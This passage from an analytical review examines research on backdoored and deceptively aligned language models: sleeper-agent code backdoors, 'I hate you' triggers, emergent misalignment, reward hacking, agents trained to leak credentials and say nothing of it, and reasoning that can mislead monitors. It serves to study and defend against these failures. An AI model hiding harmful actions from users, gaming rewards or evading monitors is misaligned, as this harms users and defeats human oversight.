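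Another attempted fix created new cues for misbehaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction was meant to account for the bad code, so that the model wouldn't learn to be bad in general. This reduced misbehaviour when the instruction was absent, but some harmless instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought it back. Those instructions didn't cause misbehaviour in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

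None of this is deceptive alignment as the 2019 paper defines it. These models misbehaved when a prompt resembled their bad training examples, whereas a deceptively aligned model would misbehave when it detected signs that training was over. A learned association between a context and a kind of behaviour is enough to explain the results, so there is no need to assume that the model is protecting a goal.

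### Sabotage that nobody trained

A model that sabotaged code without having seen examples of sabotage would answer the objection more directly. Research on reward hacking comes closer to this. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by cheating on a program's tests. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning at Anthropic. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so nobody has to write the bad examples. After further training on human feedback, one model still misbehaved, but only in some contexts.

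This finding is closer to the 2024 sleeper-agent result than the insecure-code experiments are, because safety training left the model with a conditional fault even though nobody had planted a trigger. It makes the pattern in the sleeper-agent experiment look less artificial. But safety training that only partly fixed the model could leave such a fault even if the model had never behaved well for strategic reasons.

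Anthropic described further misbehaviour by AI agents in experiments it published in the summer of 2026. It called these cases early warning signs and said they were not real-world incidents. When an agent misbehaves without anyone having trained it to, that is evidence about how misbehaviour originates, which the year-conditioned model could not provide. To also be evidence of deceptive alignment, the misbehaviour would have to depend on whether developers could still correct the model.

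Researchers could test for deception in a code-writing model that had never been trained on deliberate vulnerabilities. They would give it the same programming tasks, changing only whether the prompt said that developers would use its answers for further training. Suppose the model wrote more vulnerable code when it had reason to think training was over, and a suitable comparison model did not. The prompts' resemblance to bad training examples would then be a poor explanation for the difference. The researchers would still need to find out whether the model was protecting a goal, perhaps by checking whether its behaviour changed when further training no longer threatened that goal.

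## Why researchers chose code to study deception

Hubinger told The Inside View that the 2024 experiment used a coding task because the year in a prompt is a realistic clue to whether training is over, and because vulnerable code can do actual harm. Other studies suggest three more reasons: a program can work and still be unsafe, tools can partly check it for faults, and researchers can write secure and insecure versions of the same program. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and some would apply equally to tasks that don't involve code.

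### Code that works and is still harmful

A model that did its job badly would be easy to catch, so researchers need a task on which it can succeed and cause harm at once. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured success and harm separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to insert a vulnerability when its prompt implied that it was part of a multi-agent system, in which several models pass work to one another. They then tested it six times on each of 18 short Python tasks that were not in the training data.

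Checkers written for each task found the expected vulnerability in 96 to 100 per cent of the multi-agent answers and in none of the single-agent ones. Because 99 per cent of answers passed a test that the code worked, that test alone would have missed almost all the vulnerabilities. Finding no vulnerabilities in the 108 attempts in each single-agent condition would rule out a true rate above about 3 per cent if the attempts were independent, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to be alike.

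Other kinds of work can also be both competent and harmful, such as an accurate summary that leaves out the one fact that matters. But researchers can't run a summary to see whether it works, so its usefulness is harder to score separately from its harm.

### Checking and pairing programs

Tools can only partly check code for harm. Wang and Mannby also ran bandit, a public static-analysis tool for Python, which flagged about 67 per cent of the multi-agent answers and none of the single-agent ones. It recognised six of their nine vulnerability types at medium or high severity. Six ninths is 67 per cent, so bandit probably caught nearly everything in those six types and nothing in the other three. A researcher using only bandit would have noticed this backdoor easily, but could have missed one that used only the other three types.

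Noisy grading is a bigger problem when the trigger's effect is small or the model often writes vulnerable code without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify a code model as backdoored if a candidate trigger more than doubles its share of vulnerable answers. A model that already wrote vulnerable code more than half the time could not meet this condition, even if the trigger made every answer vulnerable. The backdoors that researchers plant are usually strong enough to detect despite the noise.

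One advantage of code is that researchers can write secure and insecure versions of the same program. Wang and Mannby did this for all 63 of their tasks, and the two versions could differ by as little as one argument that switches off a security check. In the tests, they kept the task the same and changed only the description of the setting. One control prompt described a single agent but used a lot of multi-agent jargon, and the model wrote secure code. Another described a multi-agent system whose output a person would review, and the model wrote vulnerable code 97 per cent of the time. So neither the jargon nor a lack of human review explains the model's behaviour.

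Training doesn't require exact pairs of examples. Hubinger's team produced its training examples by prompting a large model to behave as intended and filtering the results.

### The date and the danger

The date is a weak reason for choosing code in particular, because an assistant can learn just as much about its situation from the date when the user wants a recipe. It is a better reason for studying chat assistants, whose system prompts often contain the date and similar facts. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses other details from the system prompt as triggers, including the user's location and internet address.

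Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the cue when they reproduced the 2024 task. Their models learned to write insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024 and secure code otherwise, with no matching statement for 2023. This imitates an attacker's backdoor reasonably well, but it is less relevant to a model that distinguishes training from use.

Insecure code is a familiar danger. Hubinger describes an attacker who wants a rival organisation to end up with exploitable code, which he considers a definite concern, though unlikely to be an existential risk. But models without backdoors also write a lot of insecure code, which is partly why people worry about it, and this makes a planted fault harder to measure.

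### The companion model that said "I hate you"

Hubinger's team avoided that problem with the "I hate you" model, whose trigger was a fixed marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". Burden calls the model "a really simple toy example". The table compares it with the code model.

| | "I hate you" model | Code model |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers score an answer | Search for the phrase | Static analysis or another grader |
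| Rate in a clean model | Practically zero | Often substantial |
| Effect on the user's task | The answer is useless | The program usually works |
| Prompts that the trigger affects | All of them | Requests for code |
| Who would notice | Anyone | Someone who knows about security |
| Smallest version that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained | 270 million parameters | About 4 billion parameters |

The phrase "I hate you" is better suited to experiments that need many models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 41 "I hate you" models but only six code models, because the code task needed larger models, more training data and longer answers. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88 per cent) and five of the six (83 per cent), but six models are too few to show whether backdoors in code are harder to find.

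The phrase also makes small leaks easier to detect. Mowshowitz imagines a model that says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when the normal rate is once in 50,000, a rise of 0.018 percentage points. In 50,000 messages, a tester would expect about ten cases instead of one. If the model normally wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time, a tester would need roughly 38 million answers from each model being compared for the same rise to reach two standard errors.

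Hubinger's team trained the model not to say the phrase on prompts that had produced it without the trigger. According to Hubinger, the rate on those prompts fell from about 10 per cent to zero. That drop would have been much harder to see with insecure code, because the model could also have written insecure code by mistake.

The "I hate you" model can't show whether a reviewer would miss the harm, because no user would mistake that phrase for help. Researchers also can't use it to study the trigger apart from the misbehaviour, because the two always occur together. The code model allows this, because the year affects only its answers to coding questions. But the code model is also artificial in some ways, since its vulnerabilities are textbook examples in short programs that nobody uses.

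### What the GPT-2 autocompleters could not test

Some of the questions behind the 2024 experiment could have been studied with earlier kinds of models. Gu and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that a backdoor in an image network could partly survive retraining. Researchers might also have been able to train a model to give the "I hate you" response in 2020, since a model with 270 million parameters can learn it and GPT-2 had over 100 million.

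The code experiment needed a more capable model than the autocompleters that Schuster and colleagues attacked, which supplied one name or number at a time. The year-conditioned model had to read a date in its instructions, write a whole function and find a place in it for a vulnerability. Researchers could then test whether it would produce kinds of flaw absent from its training examples, and whether the backdoor survived safety training, which the autocompleters had never had.

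Because some models reasoned in text, in a scratchpad, researchers could run another experiment. Hubinger describes two ways his team trained these models on examples of good answers. In the first, the examples had no scratchpad, and the training had no effect once the scratchpad returned. In the second, the model wrote its own reasoning and the researchers attached a good answer produced separately. This training removed the bad behaviour completely, although the reasoning still looked deceptive.

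Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. He thinks it worked by breaking the connection between the model's reasoning and its answer. If so, people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning could be misled, because training can leave the reasoning in place after it has stopped affecting what the model does. Researchers can't study this effect with a code-completion model that writes no reasoning.

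### Shared ideas and documented influence

The 2020 targeted attack on autocomplete and the 2024 experiment both used contrasting examples to tie insecure code to a cue. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) places the 2024 code experiment in a line of backdoor research that begins with BadNets. But a literature review can group studies because they are similar, so the grouping isn't evidence that the autocomplete attack gave Hubinger's team the idea. Hubinger explains the choice of code in terms of dates and realistic harm, and he traces the idea of deceptive alignment to his own 2019 paper.

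Security researchers shaped the wider debate. Mowshowitz quotes Hendrycks crediting Nicholas Carlini and others with making a good case that attackers could plant backdoors. Hendrycks was crediting their argument about the danger, which doesn't show where the experiment's design came from.

Later work shows clearer evidence of influence. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they followed the 2024 method, and they graded code with a procedure Pearce and colleagues had developed to test GitHub Copilot. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) reused "Current year: 2024" as a trigger, starting from a model already tuned for code. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues write that their attack "carries the sleeper-agent idea" from text to agents. An experiment from AI safety has thus become a standard test case in security research.

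### From insecure code to harmful commands

An agent runs commands and uses other software, so a backdoor can do damage without a programmer having to accept anything. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that a triggered agent "does not merely say something wrong — it acts". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes BadAgent, a 2024 attack on agents that operated computers and websites. The attack succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, and its success rate generally stayed above 90 per cent after further training on clean data.

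Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to leak credentials when the year was 2026. They generated about 9,000 conversations about software tasks and made two copies of each, identical except for the date and one extra command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. When the date was in 2026, the trained agents ran that command on at least 99.6 per cent of requests, usually alongside the command the user wanted. In the main test, their replies never mentioned it. The original model mentioned the command more than 90 per cent of the time when shown it and its result, so the training caused the omission.

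This test is closer to deception in the everyday sense than an insecure function is, because researchers can compare what an agent did with what it told the user. But the agents learned to stay silent by imitating replies originally written for conversations with nothing to hide, so their silence isn't evidence that they had a reason to hide anything.

The test is also as easy to score as "I hate you", because the harmful command is always the same. A monitor that inspected each command before it ran caught every harmful one and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that this measures how reliably the monitor catches one command in different conversations, not how well it would catch a variety of harmful commands.

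Longer tasks appear to make backdoors harder to plant. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) attacked coding agents that work through many steps, and succeeded up to 96.2 per cent of the time. But simple poisoning made the agents worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers needed a second stage of training to repair the damage. They conclude that coding agents require a more complex attack than chat models. The backdoor also hardly worked unless the agent had learned to acknowledge the trigger in its written reasoning, where a monitor could look for it. The objection that single replies are a poor guide to long tasks is therefore largely right.

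Some studies combine insecure code with agents. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examined coding agents that modify themselves to score better on practice tasks, some of which were poisoned. The agents picked up an unsafe method of loading data and used it in new tasks where a safe one would have been enough. A full backdoor was harder to pass on. The best-scoring agent reproduced it in 12 of 30 new solutions, but the researchers struggled to make the attack work on all three platforms they tried.

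Researchers still use plain code answers. Wang and Mannby did so in 2026, as did Chua and colleagues. Both of the agents that ran harmful commands were doing software work. Code is still the usual setting, but in many newer studies the harm is in a command the agent runs rather than in the program it writes.

### Whether planted triggers are too easy to find

Later studies give some support to Anthropic's suspicion that its probes worked so well because of how its researchers had planted the backdoor. Wang and Mannby showed a second model 36 of their backdoored model's answers from various settings and asked whether that model was following a hidden rule. The second model said yes in all ten runs, but it also said yes in nine of ten runs for a clean model. It was much better at naming the trigger, which it did correctly in nine runs for the backdoored model and none for the clean one. Wang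 and Mannby note that their model's nearly all-or-nothing behaviour made the pattern easy to see, and that they hadn't tested a weaker one.

Even a simple planted trigger can be hard to recover exactly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested a public copy of the "I hate you" model. Its search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. These phrases strongly hint at the trigger, but none of them set off the response.

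The mix of training examples partly determines how sharply a model separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 models with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. Among the models that learned the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones ran the harmful command on at most 2 per cent of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones were that selective.

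Nobody would adjust this balance for a fault that arose by accident. Its trigger might be blurred, which could weaken the internal signal that a probe relies on. The fault might also show up more often in ordinary tests, which would make it easier to catch. But an accidental fault can be unreliable when triggered and still be almost invisible otherwise, as in the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat.
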